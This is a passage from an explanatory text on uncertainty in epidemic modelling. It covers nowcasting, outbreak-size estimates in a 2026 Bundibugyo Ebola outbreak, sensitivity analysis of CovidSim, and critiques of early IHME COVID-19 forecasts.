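If hospitals have reported 120 admissions for a date, and 30% to 50% of admissions are normally reported by this point, the true number is about 240 to 400. Chance adds a little more uncertainty. Even if we knew that exactly 40% are normally reported by now, 120 reports would be consistent with a total of roughly 260 to 340.

Without this correction, the curve nearly always falls at the end. Suppose a hospital system admits 300 patients every day and has reported 10% of them after one day, 40% after two, 70% after three and 90% after four. A graph of the last four days would show 270, 210, 120 and 30 admissions, although the true number has not changed. A nowcast restores the flat line, but its estimates for the latest days are much less certain. If the share reported after one day can vary from 5% to 15%, those 30 reports could mean anywhere from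 200 to 600 admissions.

The method assumes that current delays resemble past ones. When wards are overwhelmed, staff may fall behind with their reports. If the share reported drops to 20%, the 120 admissions represent 600 patients, well above the range of 240 to 400, and the government would underestimate demand when doing so is most dangerous. Nowcasting also corrects only for delay, so it cannot account for infections that are never tested.

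### Estimating an outbreak from exported cases

Early in an outbreak, the affected region may have so few tests that its own records say little about the outbreak's size. Neighbouring countries may be better at finding infected travellers, and modellers can work backwards from those:

$$\text{total cases} = \frac{\text{exported cases detected}}{\text{daily probability of travel} \times \text{detection window}}$$

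The detection window is the average number of days between infection and detection, during which an infected person could cross the border. The denominator of the formula is therefore the chance that an infected person travels and is recorded in another country. Five exported cases imply 5,000 infections if that chance is one in 1,000, but 2,500 if it is one in 500.

Imperial College London used this approach for Wuhan in January 2020. It relies on infected people travelling as often as everyone else and staying abroad long enough for a doctor to find them. It also uses very few cases, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot.

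### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

All these problems arose together in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in the spring of 2026, during an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire species of Ebola. A local test designed for the Zaire species came back negative, and the virus spread undetected for several weeks before genetic sequencing identified it on 14 May (*The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*).

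By 20 May the DRC had reported 516 suspected Ebola cases, including 131 deaths, and Uganda had found two infected travellers. A team from Imperial, the World Health Organization (WHO) and institutes in both countries estimated the size of the outbreak in two ways (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

They began with the exported cases. Border posts counted about 1,871 people a day entering Uganda from Ituri, a province of 4.4 million, so roughly one resident in 2,350 crossed each day, or one in 157 over a 15-day detection window. Two exported cases therefore implied about 313 cases, with a 95% interval of 39 to 870. The border counts came from four weekly reports, not all of which covered every post, and they may have missed informal crossings. If more people crossed than the posts counted, the outbreak was smaller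 than estimated.

The team also worked backwards from deaths. Dividing deaths by the share of patients who die gives too few cases in a growing outbreak, because many recent patients will die later. Their formula corrects for this:

$$C = \frac{D}{\text{CFR}}\left(1+\frac{r}{b}\right)^{a}$$

Here C is the number of cases, D the number of deaths, CFR the share of cases who die, and r the daily growth rate. The constants a (4.42) and b (0.388 a day) describe the time from first symptoms to death, which averaged 11 days in an earlier Bundibugyo outbreak. Dividing 131 deaths by a CFR of 33% gives about 400 cases. Correcting for growth raises this to 678 if cases double every 14 days and to 1,092 if they double every seven, but nobody yet knew which doubling time was right.

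The summary gave "approximately 400 to 900 cases" and warned that more than 1,000 was possible, but the central estimates in the team's tables ran from 235 to 1,386. A planner who read only the headline range would have missed the estimate for a fast-growing outbreak with a low CFR, the scenario needing the most beds.

Using data from a week later, the team reported a much wider range of 280 to 2,520 cases. By then the DRC had recorded 240 suspected or confirmed deaths, and McCabe and colleagues assumed that Ebola had caused between 30% and 100% of them. At 30%, with a CFR of 33% and cases doubling every 10 days, they estimated 451 cases (95% interval 396 to 511). That interval reflects only chance variation in the number of deaths. If Ebola had caused all 240 deaths, the same CFR and doubling time would give about 1,500 cases, nearly three times the interval's upper limit.

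They argued that the broad agreement between the two methods was evidence that many cases were going undetected. This evidence is weak because ranges that wide were almost certain to overlap. At the lowest assumed share of deaths, the estimate of 451 was also not far above the 381 cases that laboratories had confirmed by 3 June.

Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), from a modelling group led by Northeastern University in the United States, also showed how its estimate depended on the number of exported cases that other places had missed. The group estimated 1,047 infections if the four detected exported cases, one of them in another Congolese province, were the only ones, and 1,944 if there had been eight.

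Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, found that the travel assumptions mattered even more. In a border survey from March 2020, 65% of trips from the affected provinces to Uganda lasted less than a day, and 91% lasted a week or less. An infected person who crosses for an afternoon will almost certainly be home before a doctor detects the infection. The time available to detect a case in Uganda is the length of the trip, up to 15 days, and averages about 2.8 days over all trips. Three exported cases then imply about 2,500 cases in the DRC, compared with 460 if every traveller stayed at least 15 days.

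People's reasons for travelling bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* reports that colleagues in Uganda told the researchers the infected travellers had come for medical care. Sick people looking for a hospital are more likely to cross the border than the general population, so including them makes the outbreak look too large. WHO reports described all 15 cases imported into Uganda by 21 June as people who had travelled for care. When Kim and colleagues excluded such travellers, no exported cases remained, and the formula gave a central estimate of zero even though there was clearly an outbreak.

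Only the upper limit was then informative. It was 1,610 cases for Ituri with a 15-day window, and ranged from 1,282 to 2,956 across all the versions that allowed for short trips. This limit does not firmly rule out a larger outbreak. It is the outbreak size at which the formula predicts 1.92 exported cases, and an outbreak that large would still export none about 15% of the time. Using a 5% chance instead would raise the limit from 1,610 to about 2,500.

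By mid-June, the epiforecasts group was fitting one model to suspected and confirmed cases, deaths and exported cases together. The model estimates both the number of infections and how completely each source records events (epiforecasts, *BVDOutbreakSize*, 2026).

| Estimate | Evidence used | Size of the outbreak in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues, 20 May | Two exported cases; 131 deaths | 400 to 900 cases |
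| Epistorm, 22 May | Four exported cases | Medians of 1,047 to 1,944 infections |
| McCabe and colleagues, 27 May | Three exported cases; 240 deaths | 280 to 2,520 cases |
| Kim and colleagues, allowing for short trips | Three exported cases | Central estimates of 2,154 to 4,617 cases |
| Kim and colleagues, also leaving out travel for care | No exported cases | Upper limits of 1,282 to 2,956 cases |
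| epiforecasts, 13 June | All sources together | 2,321 to 8,011 infections (90% interval) |

These figures refer to different dates in a growing outbreak, so they should not all match. Converting them into multiples of the reported total does not make them comparable if groups count reported cases differently. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) listed Imperial's mid-May estimate as 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported count and the later epiforecasts estimate as 3.0 to 10.2 times. The epiforecasts multiple compares infections with laboratory-confirmed cases. Imperial's only makes sense if the reported count included suspected cases, since the DRC had confirmed 33 cases by 18 May. A reader could easily conclude that detection had fallen sharply within a month, when much of the difference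 came from what each group counted as a reported case.

The size of the outbreak in May is still uncertain, even with later counts. In August, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said that experts believed the authorities were finding only 30% to 40% of cases, partly because patients often had mild symptoms without bleeding (Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (2026)). By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That is a death rate of 49%, compared with 33% in earlier outbreaks. If the true rate is still 33% and all deaths have been counted, there have been about 17,000 cases. But some deaths have probably been missed too, and late treatment may have raised the death rate.

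### Showing readers that data are incomplete

Counts for the most recent days are incomplete, so a graph that draws them in the same way as older counts can appear to show a fall that has not happened. The simplest remedy is to shade the incomplete days grey, which policymakers interviewed about such graphs liked. Readers can then see that the last few counts are unreliable, but not what the final counts are likely to be. Drawing a nowcast with its uncertainty interval over the grey counts adds that estimate. Leaving out the latest days also removes the false fall, but readers then see real changes later.

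On 4 October 2020, Public Health England announced that 15,841 positive tests from the previous week or so were missing from the national figures because a spreadsheet file had run out of rows. From 29 September to 2 October, the published UK totals had stayed at about 7,000 cases a day, which looked like a plateau. The total for 2 October should have been nearly 12,000. Officials then added the missing cases to the weekend's figures, and the count jumped to almost 23,000 on the Sunday, which looked like a sudden surge. A note explained the jump, but readers had no warning that the earlier totals were incomplete. Routine shading of the most recent days would have helped only in part, because the gap came from a fault nobody had noticed and reached back further than the usual delay.

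When a publisher lists its revisions, policymakers can tell whether a higher figure reflects a growing outbreak or a changed method. The first page of the 20 May Ebola update stated that deaths had risen from 88 to 131 and that the team had corrected its range for the CFR. The epiforecasts group keeps old versions of its report and shows how its estimate has changed between them.

If officials cannot agree on a starting figure, modellers can run a scenario for each candidate. CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) fitted its model to three assumed death totals. Comparing the results shows how much the projection depends on the records, if the summary reports all three. ECDC's account of the headline results gives the projections that assume 50 deaths.

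Dropping an unreliable measure can remove information that no other measure supplies. By early June 2026, the DRC's situation reports no longer included suspected Ebola cases and deaths. This was reasonable, since many of those patients may have had other diseases. But the epiforecasts model got most of its information from the suspected counts, and it now had to use older figures for them. The change also made the outbreak look less deadly to anyone comparing reports, because the figure fell from 240 suspected or confirmed deaths on 27 May to 64 confirmed deaths on 3 June. If the reports had kept suspected and confirmed counts under separate labels, readers could have seen that the definition had changed, and modellers could have kept using the suspected counts.

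## Measuring uncertainty from parameters and chance

Even with complete and prompt records, modellers would still be unsure about the future, because many sets of parameters fit the same records and infection depends partly on chance. Modellers measure both kinds of uncertainty by running a model many times with different parameters and random events.

### From plausible inputs to an interval

Modellers first give each uncertain parameter a distribution, which assigns a probability to each value the parameter might have. If there are good clinical studies, the distribution may be a bell-shaped curve around a best estimate. If little is known, modellers often choose a range, such as three to six days for the latent period, and treat every value in it as equally likely.

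The computer then draws sets of values, each containing one value per parameter. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since even three values for each of 19 parameters would require more than a billion runs. Random draws need far fewer runs but can miss parts of a parameter's range. A common remedy is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's distribution into as many equally likely slices as there are runs and draws one value from each. Even 100 runs then cover the whole range of every parameter.

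After running the model with each set, the modeller compares the results with the recorded data. The simplest method discards every run that misses the data by more than a chosen margin. A more refined method keeps all the runs and gives more weight to those that fit better:

$$w_i = \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}$$

Here w is the weight of parameter set i, and L is its likelihood, meaning the probability of the recorded data if those parameter values were correct. Finally, the modeller finds the median and 95% interval across the runs, weighting each run by w.

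Suppose an outbreak began with 10 new infections a day, and its daily growth rate is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. On day 10, the records show 30 new infections. If the records are complete and the count varies only by chance, the three rates receive these weights:

| Daily growth rate | Infections expected on day 10 | Weight after seeing 30 | Infections projected for day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
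| 0.05 | 16 | 1% | 74 |
| 0.10 | 27 | 92% | 546 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 7% | 4,034 |

A single count makes the lowest rate very unlikely. The highest rate keeps a weight of 7%, and a 95% interval leaves out only the top 2.5%, so the interval for day 40 extends to 4,034, although the median is 546. A real analysis would do the same calculation with hundreds of rates.

Fitting also links the parameters to one another. With a growth rate of 0.2 a day, the SEIR formula gives an R0 of 3.2 for latent and infectious periods of 3 and 5 days, but 6.6 if both periods are twice as long. Choosing each value separately could combine the R0 of 6.6 with the shorter periods. Infections would then double in less than two days instead of three and a half, which contradicts the data. Projections should therefore use whole sets of fitted values rather than a separate range for each parameter.

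Measuring uncertainty from parameters and chance is slow with large models. According to Ferguson, his team at Imperial used simple Latin hypercube sampling in March 2020 to fit CovidSim, the model behind Report 9. In July the team switched to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that steps from one parameter set to another, mostly among sets that fit well. By the end of 2020, the team was refitting a simpler model every week to deaths, cases, hospital data and several kinds of survey.

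### Changing one input or all of them

In a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies one parameter, holds the rest at their best estimates, and records how much the result changes. The method takes few runs and is easy to explain, but it doesn't show what happens when several estimates are wrong at once.

Suppose R0 is 2.4 and distancing blocks 65% of transmission, so that R is 0.84. If R0 is really 2.8, R rises to 0.98. If R0 is 2.4 but distancing blocks only 60%, R rises to 0.96. The epidemic shrinks in both cases, and a minister who saw only these two tests would conclude that the policy was safe. If both errors occur together, R is 1.12 and the epidemic grows.

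Varying all the parameters together reveals such combinations. It also lets modellers calculate how much each parameter contributes to the total uncertainty, using a measure called the first-order Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid \theta_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Y is the result, such as total deaths, and θ is one of the parameters. The numerator measures how much the average result changes as that parameter changes. An index of 0.3 means that learning the parameter's exact value would remove, on average, 30% of the variance in the result. If the parameters are independent and their indices add up to less than 1, the remainder comes from interactions between parameters, as with R0 and distancing above. A government can use the indices to decide which study to fund first.

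### Why small input errors grow

A growth rate of 0.10 a day multiplies daily infections by about 20 over 30 days, and a rate of 0.15 multiplies them by about 90. The second rate is only 1.5 times the first, but its result is 4.5 times as large. The ratio between two such projections is

$$e^{(r_2 - r_1)t}$$

so it depends on the difference between the rates and on the time, t. For these two rates it is 2 after two weeks, 4.5 after 30 days and 20 after 60 days.

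According to an article in Physics, the American Physical Society's online magazine, this sensitivity restricts epidemic forecasts to the near future and, unlike poor data or an unrealistic model, can't be fixed. That is a little too pessimistic, because halving the error in the growth rate doubles the time before two projections differ by a factor of two, from 14 days to 28 in this example. Within those 28 days, however, policy or behaviour may well have changed the growth rate.

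Some model results are much less sensitive to parameter errors than others. In the simplest model, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 only increases the share of people eventually infected in an uncontrolled epidemic from about 80% to about 90%, because both epidemics run out of susceptible people. The timing of the peak changes far more. The number of infections is very sensitive to R when a policy holds R just below 1. With R at 0.9, 100 infected people lead to 900 further infections before transmission ends. With R at 0.95, they lead to 1,900, so an error of less than 6% in R more than doubles the result. A modeller therefore needs to report sensitivity for the number a policymaker will use.

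### Chance when few people are infected

Even when every parameter is known exactly, two outbreaks can turn out differently. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average. If everyone is equally infectious, an outbreak that starts with one case has about a 20% chance of dying out by itself. If instead one person in five infects ten others on average and the rest infect nobody, the overall average is still two, but the chance of dying out is 84%. With ten initial cases, the chance is close to zero in the first situation and about 18% in the second. With 100 cases, it is negligible in both.

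Chance also affects the size of the outbreaks that don't die out. When everyone is equally infectious and R is 2, the standard deviation of an outbreak's later size is about equal to its average size if it starts from one case, a tenth of the average if it starts from 100, and a hundredth if it starts from 10,000. Parameter uncertainty does not shrink in this way, because a wrong value of R biases the forecast for every chain of infection in the same direction. The main source of uncertainty is therefore chance in a new outbreak, but usually the parameters in a large one.

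Small case numbers also make the parameters harder to estimate. If 10 people infect 20 others, R could plausibly be from 1.2 to 3.1. If 1,000 people infect 2,000 others, the range is 1.9 to 2.1. Modellers can pool cases over a longer period to estimate R more precisely, but they will then be slower to notice a change in it (Thompson, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2020, *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies*). This trade-off matters near the end of a wave, when governments are deciding whether to lift restrictions.

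To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a modeller runs each parameter set many times, changing only the random events. The total variance then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid \theta]\big)$$

The first part is the average spread among runs with the same parameters, which is due to chance. The second is the spread between the averages of different parameter sets. Suppose three equally likely sets give averages of 200, 400 and 600 hospital admissions, and runs within each set vary by chance with a standard deviation of 100. The overall standard deviation is about 191. Knowing the parameters exactly would reduce it to 100.

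Many published analyses leave out the uncertainty due to chance. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* that this misleads policymakers about the risk of a very large epidemic. They derived a formula for the variance due to chance and showed that it compounds, because chance variation in early infections changes the number of people who can infect others later. In one simulated epidemic, the second wave was smaller on average than the first but more uncertain, even though the parameters were known exactly and there was no superspreading.

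They then applied the method to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. With transmission at the top of its plausible range, an outbreak restarted from the beginning could have died out or grown to more than six times its actual size. For a forecast made on day 60, including chance made the uncertainty only 1.3 times as large, and the range forecast without chance already contained the actual outcome. The claim that ignoring chance "drastically underestimates" risk therefore applies better to forecasts made in the first days of an outbreak than to one made two months in.

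Penn and colleagues' second example was the UK in early 2020. They started a simulated epidemic on 31 January, let R0 range from 2 to 4, and used values that scientists largely knew by 16 March. Once they included chance, there could have been more than four times as many deaths by that date as actually occurred. They suggest that this kind of calculation could provide a reasonable worst case when surveillance is poor. Their calculation probably overstates the role of chance in Britain, because travellers brought in the virus repeatedly, and many separate chains of infection are less likely than a few to all spread unusually fast or all spread unusually slowly.

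### Testing CovidSim

CovidSim simulates every person in a country and so has an unusually large number of parameters. In 2020, researchers led by University College London (UCL) and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, tested how uncertainty in those parameters affected its projections. They counted 940, according to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* (2020). Many of these, such as the vaccination settings, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 to vary in exploratory tests and then kept the 19 that had the most effect.

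They gave each of the 19 parameters an upper and a lower limit and treated all values in between as equally likely. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios from Report 9. Both scenarios combined isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households, social distancing, and closure of schools and universities. Distancing and closures began when weekly admissions to intensive care rose above one threshold and stopped when admissions fell below another.

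| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care admissions that start distancing and closures | 60 | 400 |
| Level below which they stop | 15 | 300 |
| Standard deviation of inputs, as a share of their average | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Standard deviation of deaths, as a share of their average | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Variance due to the three most influential parameters | About 50% | About 67% |

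The amplification is the relative spread of the results divided by the relative spread of the inputs. CWI gives it as "up to 300%", which means a factor of three. CWI also calls the input changes "slight", which is less accurate because the researchers let the delay before a sick person isolates vary from half a day to three and a half days.

The three most influential parameters were that delay, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the latent period, which mattered mainly at the start. The first two concerned how well a policy would work, so clinical studies of the virus could not have determined them. Interactions between parameters accounted for roughly 10% to 20% of the variance, and an analysis that varied one parameter at a time would have missed them.

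Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average in the new analysis was almost twice as high, and a few runs produced five or six times the report's figure. The choice of inputs probably explains part of the increase, because the range for the isolation delay was centred on two days, while Imperial had used one. In the looser scenario, a single run with Imperial's values reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible values produced that total in under 200 days.

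Even these wide ranges did not match the UK's recorded deaths. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few deaths. The looser one came closer, but its deaths also rose too late, which suggests that the epidemic had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. Setting the thresholds to match the dates when Britain tightened and eased its restrictions hardly improved the results.

All 3,000 runs of a scenario shared the same R0, thresholds and equations, so the interval could not account for errors in them. The researchers also did not weight the runs by their fit to data, though they suggested doing so in future work. Weighting would have favoured the runs with more deaths and earlier growth. Chance was not the explanation, because the projections varied much less when the researchers changed only the random events than when they changed the parameters.

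### The criticism of Report 9 and Ferguson's reply

Peter Coveney of UCL, who led the project behind the analysis, concluded that governments should base forecasts of deaths on many runs with slightly different assumptions, and should receive probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of one number. He added that the uncertainty was no reason to disregard modelling, and praised Imperial for publishing the code that made the test possible. That summer, 22 experts had complained more broadly that too many COVID-19 models were opaque about their uncertainty and too precise in their claims, as Vowles reported in *Role models* (2020).

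Ferguson accepts that Report 9 contained only limited uncertainty analysis. CovidSim needed so much computing that the team could not test everything in the time available, so they varied R0 and the thresholds for starting and stopping restrictions. With more time, they would have tried a wider range of values for the effectiveness of each policy, especially social distancing and household quarantine. Ferguson believes that Whitty and Vallance understood the uncertainties from the caveats in the papers and from discussion. He also maintains that in a fast-moving crisis, a best effort at modelling, preferably by several groups, is far better than none.

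Ferguson's reply is convincing on mitigation, because that conclusion held across a wide range of severity. It is weaker on which measures would bring R below 1. The team tested R0 values from 2.0 to 2.6, which implied that infections doubled every 3.8 to 5 days, but it later estimated that R0 in mid-March was 2.8 to 3. Ferguson says that this made little difference to the projections for mitigation, but meant that only the most intensive package in the report could be expected to suppress the epidemic, which a minister choosing between packages needed to know.

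Lack of computing time is only a partial excuse. Soon afterwards, the team used a much simpler model for a report covering every country and got almost identical results for the UK. A simple model can't represent household quarantine directly, but the team could have used one to show within hours how the results would change if distancing worked less well than expected.

### Uncertainty analysis as part of comparing policies

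The tests on CovidSim came months after the government had used its results, but modellers can now build the same kind of analysis into a policy study from the start. In *Essential Workers at Risk*, Amona, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) simulated individuals in families, workplaces and schools, and used Bayesian methods to allow for uncertainty in transmission rates, recovery times and mortality. They compared unrestricted movement, school closures, limits on essential workers' movements, and a rota with groups of essential workers taking turns at work. The rota substantially reduced transmission among those workers even without quarantine, and adding quarantine further reduced infections and deaths.

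These results come from simulations, and a government considering a rota would also want to know how they would change if some employers ignored it. The CovidSim analysis suggests that such assumptions about how well a policy works can matter as much as the properties of the disease.

Comparisons between policies can be more certain than the projections they come from. Suppose one plausible parameter set gives 1,000 deaths without a rota and 700 with it, while another gives 5,000 and 3,500. The rota reduces deaths by 30% in both cases, but the two ranges, 1,000 to 5,000 and 700 to 3,500, overlap so much that a reader might think the rota made no clear difference. To show the effect, modellers need to run both policies with the same parameter sets, calculate the difference for each set, and report an interval for that difference alongside the intervals for each policy.

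## Accounting for uncertainty about the model itself

Varying a model's parameters does not test its equations. Uncertainty about the equations, called structural uncertainty, remains even when a model fits well, because models with different equations often fit the same early data equally well but lead to different conclusions about what a government has to do.

### Three values of R from the same data

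The formulas for converting a growth rate into R are an example. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, and the generation time, or gap between one infection and the next, averages six days. Three modelling teams accept both numbers but use different formulas, because they make different assumptions about how the generation time varies from case to case:

| Assumption | Formula | R | Immunity threshold |
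|---|---|---|---|
| No latent period; exponential infectious period averaging six days | 1 + rT | 2.2 | 55% |
| Exponential latent and infectious periods averaging three days each | (1 + rL)(1 + rD) | 2.56 | 61% |
| Every generation time is exactly six days | e^(rT) | 3.3 | 70% |

An exponentially distributed period has the same chance of ending every day, so it is short for many people and very long for a few. The immunity threshold, the share of the population that must be immune before infections stop growing, is 1 − 1/R if people mix evenly.

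Early case counts cannot show which team is right, because all three models produce the same curve. If the government blocked 60% of transmission, R would fall to 0.88 in the model with no latent period (infections halve about every five weeks), 1.02 in the model with one (infections stay almost level), and 1.33 in the model with a fixed generation time (infections double about every two weeks).

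Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that all three formulas are versions of one equation:

$$\frac{1}{R} = \int_0^\infty e^{-ra}\,g(a)\,da$$

Here g(a) is the relative frequency of a generation time of a days. The factor e^(−ra) gives short generation times more weight, because an infection passed on early has more time to multiply. If generation times vary, the early infections add more to growth than the late ones take away, so a lower R explains the growth in the data. A fixed generation time therefore gives the highest possible R for a given growth rate and average generation time.

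The choice of formula for R matters more when an epidemic grows a lot within one generation. For the 1918 influenza pandemic, with growth of 0.20 a day and an average generation time of 2.85 days, Wallinga and Lipsitch got values of R between 1.57 and 1.77. For hepatitis C, with growth of about 0.1 a year and a generation time of 20 years, the values were 2.9 and 6.8. Records of who infected whom can narrow the range, but a new disease has few of them. For influenza, Japanese data on spread within households put R at 1.73, close to the upper limit of 1.77.

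### Seven early estimates for Wuhan

Between 23 and 26 January 2020, seven teams published estimates of R0 for the outbreak in Wuhan, mostly using the same reports of confirmed cases. The five that gave a central estimate ranged from 2.2 to 5.47. Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, compared them by breaking each one down into a growth rate, an average generation time T, and a measure of how much generation times vary:

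$$R_0 = (1 + \kappa r T)^{1/\kappa}$$

The last quantity, κ (kappa), is the variance of the generation time divided by the square of its average. Setting κ to 1, 0.5 and very close to 0 reproduces the three rows of the table above.

None of the seven teams allowed for uncertainty in κ. One team put R0 at 3.8, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 4.0. On 28 January it revised the estimate to 3.11, well below its earlier interval, with a new interval more than four times as wide. Another team estimated R0 at 5.47, or 3.30 if the share of cases reported had doubled between 17 and 20 January.

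Park and colleagues averaged the three components across the teams and calculated R0 from the averages. They got 3.0, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.6, which was wider than the intervals of six of the seven teams. This range corresponds to an immunity threshold of 52% to 78%. They thought even this interval was more likely to be too narrow than too wide, because the teams had relied on overlapping data, so their estimates were not independent.

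More data would not have solved the problem without better information about generation times. As case counts accumulate, modellers can estimate the growth rate more precisely, so an interval that reflects only uncertainty in the growth rate narrows. The narrower interval is more misleading because the generation-time assumption is still just as uncertain.

### Why simple models can look more certain

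A simple model can give a narrower interval than a complicated one without being more accurate. In *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, Thorén and Gerlee (2024) call a model rigid if it can produce only a few shapes of epidemic. A rigid model usually has few parameters, and a few parameters can be estimated more precisely than many from the same data. A model that can produce only one symmetrical peak may therefore give a narrow interval even when the epidemic has two peaks or a long tail.

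One way to detect errors in the model itself is to measure coverage, which is how often past prediction intervals contained the observed value. Coverage reflects every source of error, so low coverage shows that the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place, but not why. It also can't be measured until the outcomes are known.

### The early IHME forecasts

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published its first forecasts of US deaths and hospital demand on 26 March 2020. Three days later, Deborah Birx cited them at a White House briefing, and they became some of the most influential in the country.

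IHME did not simulate infections. Transmission models of the time were projecting millions of deaths, and its researchers thought these models failed to account for people changing their behaviour, as *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains. Instead, they fitted a bell curve to the daily deaths in each place:

$$\text{deaths on day } t = \frac{N}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(t-m)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

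N is the final number of deaths, m is the date of the peak, and σ (sigma) sets how quickly deaths rise and fall. The date of the peak depended on when a place had introduced social distancing, and estimates for places with few deaths drew on data from places with more. According to Aravkin (2020), who worked on the model, the forecasts assumed that existing measures would stay in place and that the remaining ones would follow within 21 days. Later versions shortened that period to seven days.

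A bell curve is symmetrical, so deaths must fall as fast as they rose. If 30,000 people have died by the peak, the curve implies a total of 60,000, regardless of the data on transmission. In many places deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. No values of N, m and σ could reproduce that slow decline, so the interval could not include it. During April the team began combining several overlapping bell curves, which allowed wider and lopsided peaks.

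The forecast totals rose and fell as new data arrived. Manchester Ink Link, a New Hampshire news site, republished the institute's 1 April update. The next update is in the site's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*, and the mid-April figures are in Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy*.

| Release in 2020 | Projected US deaths in the first wave | 95% interval |
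|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| 1 April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 |
| Early April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 |
| Mid-April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |

GeekWire reported that the projection had risen again, to about 74,000, by the end of April. The actual count passed 60,000 before the end of that month and 125,000 by 1 July, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. The July count was already near the top of the mid-April interval, though the projection ran until 4 August.

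The forecasts of daily deaths had a worse record. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) cites a finding that, between 29 March and 2 April, IHME's 95% intervals for individual states contained only 27% to 51% of the recorded daily deaths. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) found that the intervals for New York did better a week ahead than a day ahead, in both the original model and the latest update it tested. This was probably because the intervals were narrow at short range but reported deaths still jumped from day to day. Some of those jumps came from reporting delays, so structural error was not the only cause of the misses.

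IHME was not unusual in this. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* also tested forecasts of New York deaths from other groups, including the University of Texas and the Los Alamos National Laboratory. For most models, no more than 30% of daily forecasts were within 10% of the actual number.

### Criticism of IHME and the institute's replies

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, pointed out that IHME's intervals did not account for errors in the death records, mistakes in the choice of curve, or doubt about when distancing would start and how well it would work. They also objected that people were reading the upper limits as a worst case. The model implied that less than 5% of the population would be infected, and a higher share would mean more deaths than the upper limits.

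A state government could have recognised this without building its own model. Perencevich and Sewell (2020), two University of Iowa researchers, helped review the IHME forecast for Iowa, which stood at 420 deaths on 7 April. The reviewers accepted it as a reasonable estimate of the likely course but warned that it appeared to understate the risk of a more serious outbreak. This warning is more useful to a governor than a general statement that models are uncertain, because it identifies the direction in which the forecast may be wrong.

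IHME acknowledged the low coverage and changed its method. From 5 April it tested the model on data it had not yet seen, recorded the size of the errors at each forecast horizon, and used them to set the width of new intervals. Coverage then rose above 95%, although the central forecasts improved little, if at all. This method includes structural errors that have already shown up, but it could not include errors in forecasting the decline, because few places were far past their peaks at the time.

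IHME's director, Christopher Murray, attributed its revisions to new data from the states, and the institute advised readers in one update not to treat a change as meaningful if the old and new intervals overlapped a lot. This is a fair defense of the revisions to the national total, because the intervals were wide enough to allow for large changes. *Updated COVID-19 peak dates, state by state*, from Becker's Hospital Review, noted that IHME also recommended that decision-makers use a variety of models.

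Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, offers a different defence. The institute headed its web page "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Schroeder therefore reads the figure of 60,000 deaths as a projection for a best-case scenario that never happened, so the 107,000 deaths by the end of May do not prove it wrong. Schroeder concedes that Murray said he was willing to make a forecast.

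The defence is sound for deaths from late May onwards, but not for those in April. Because of the delay between infection and death, most people who died in April had caught the virus before the assumed measures could have protected them. The country would have passed 60,000 deaths at about the same time even if every state had followed the scenario from the second week of April. The scenario also can't explain why the next day's deaths fell outside the intervals.

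*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* records that IHME used the curve-fitting model until 29 April and then replaced it with a hybrid that included an SEIR model. The new model projected many more deaths. Zelner and colleagues criticised the institute for attributing the increase to states relaxing social distancing rather than to its change of model. A policymaker given that explanation would think the epidemic had worsened and the earlier forecast had been right when it was made. To separate the two effects, IHME could have run the old and new models on the same data and assumptions and published the difference.

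### Combining several models

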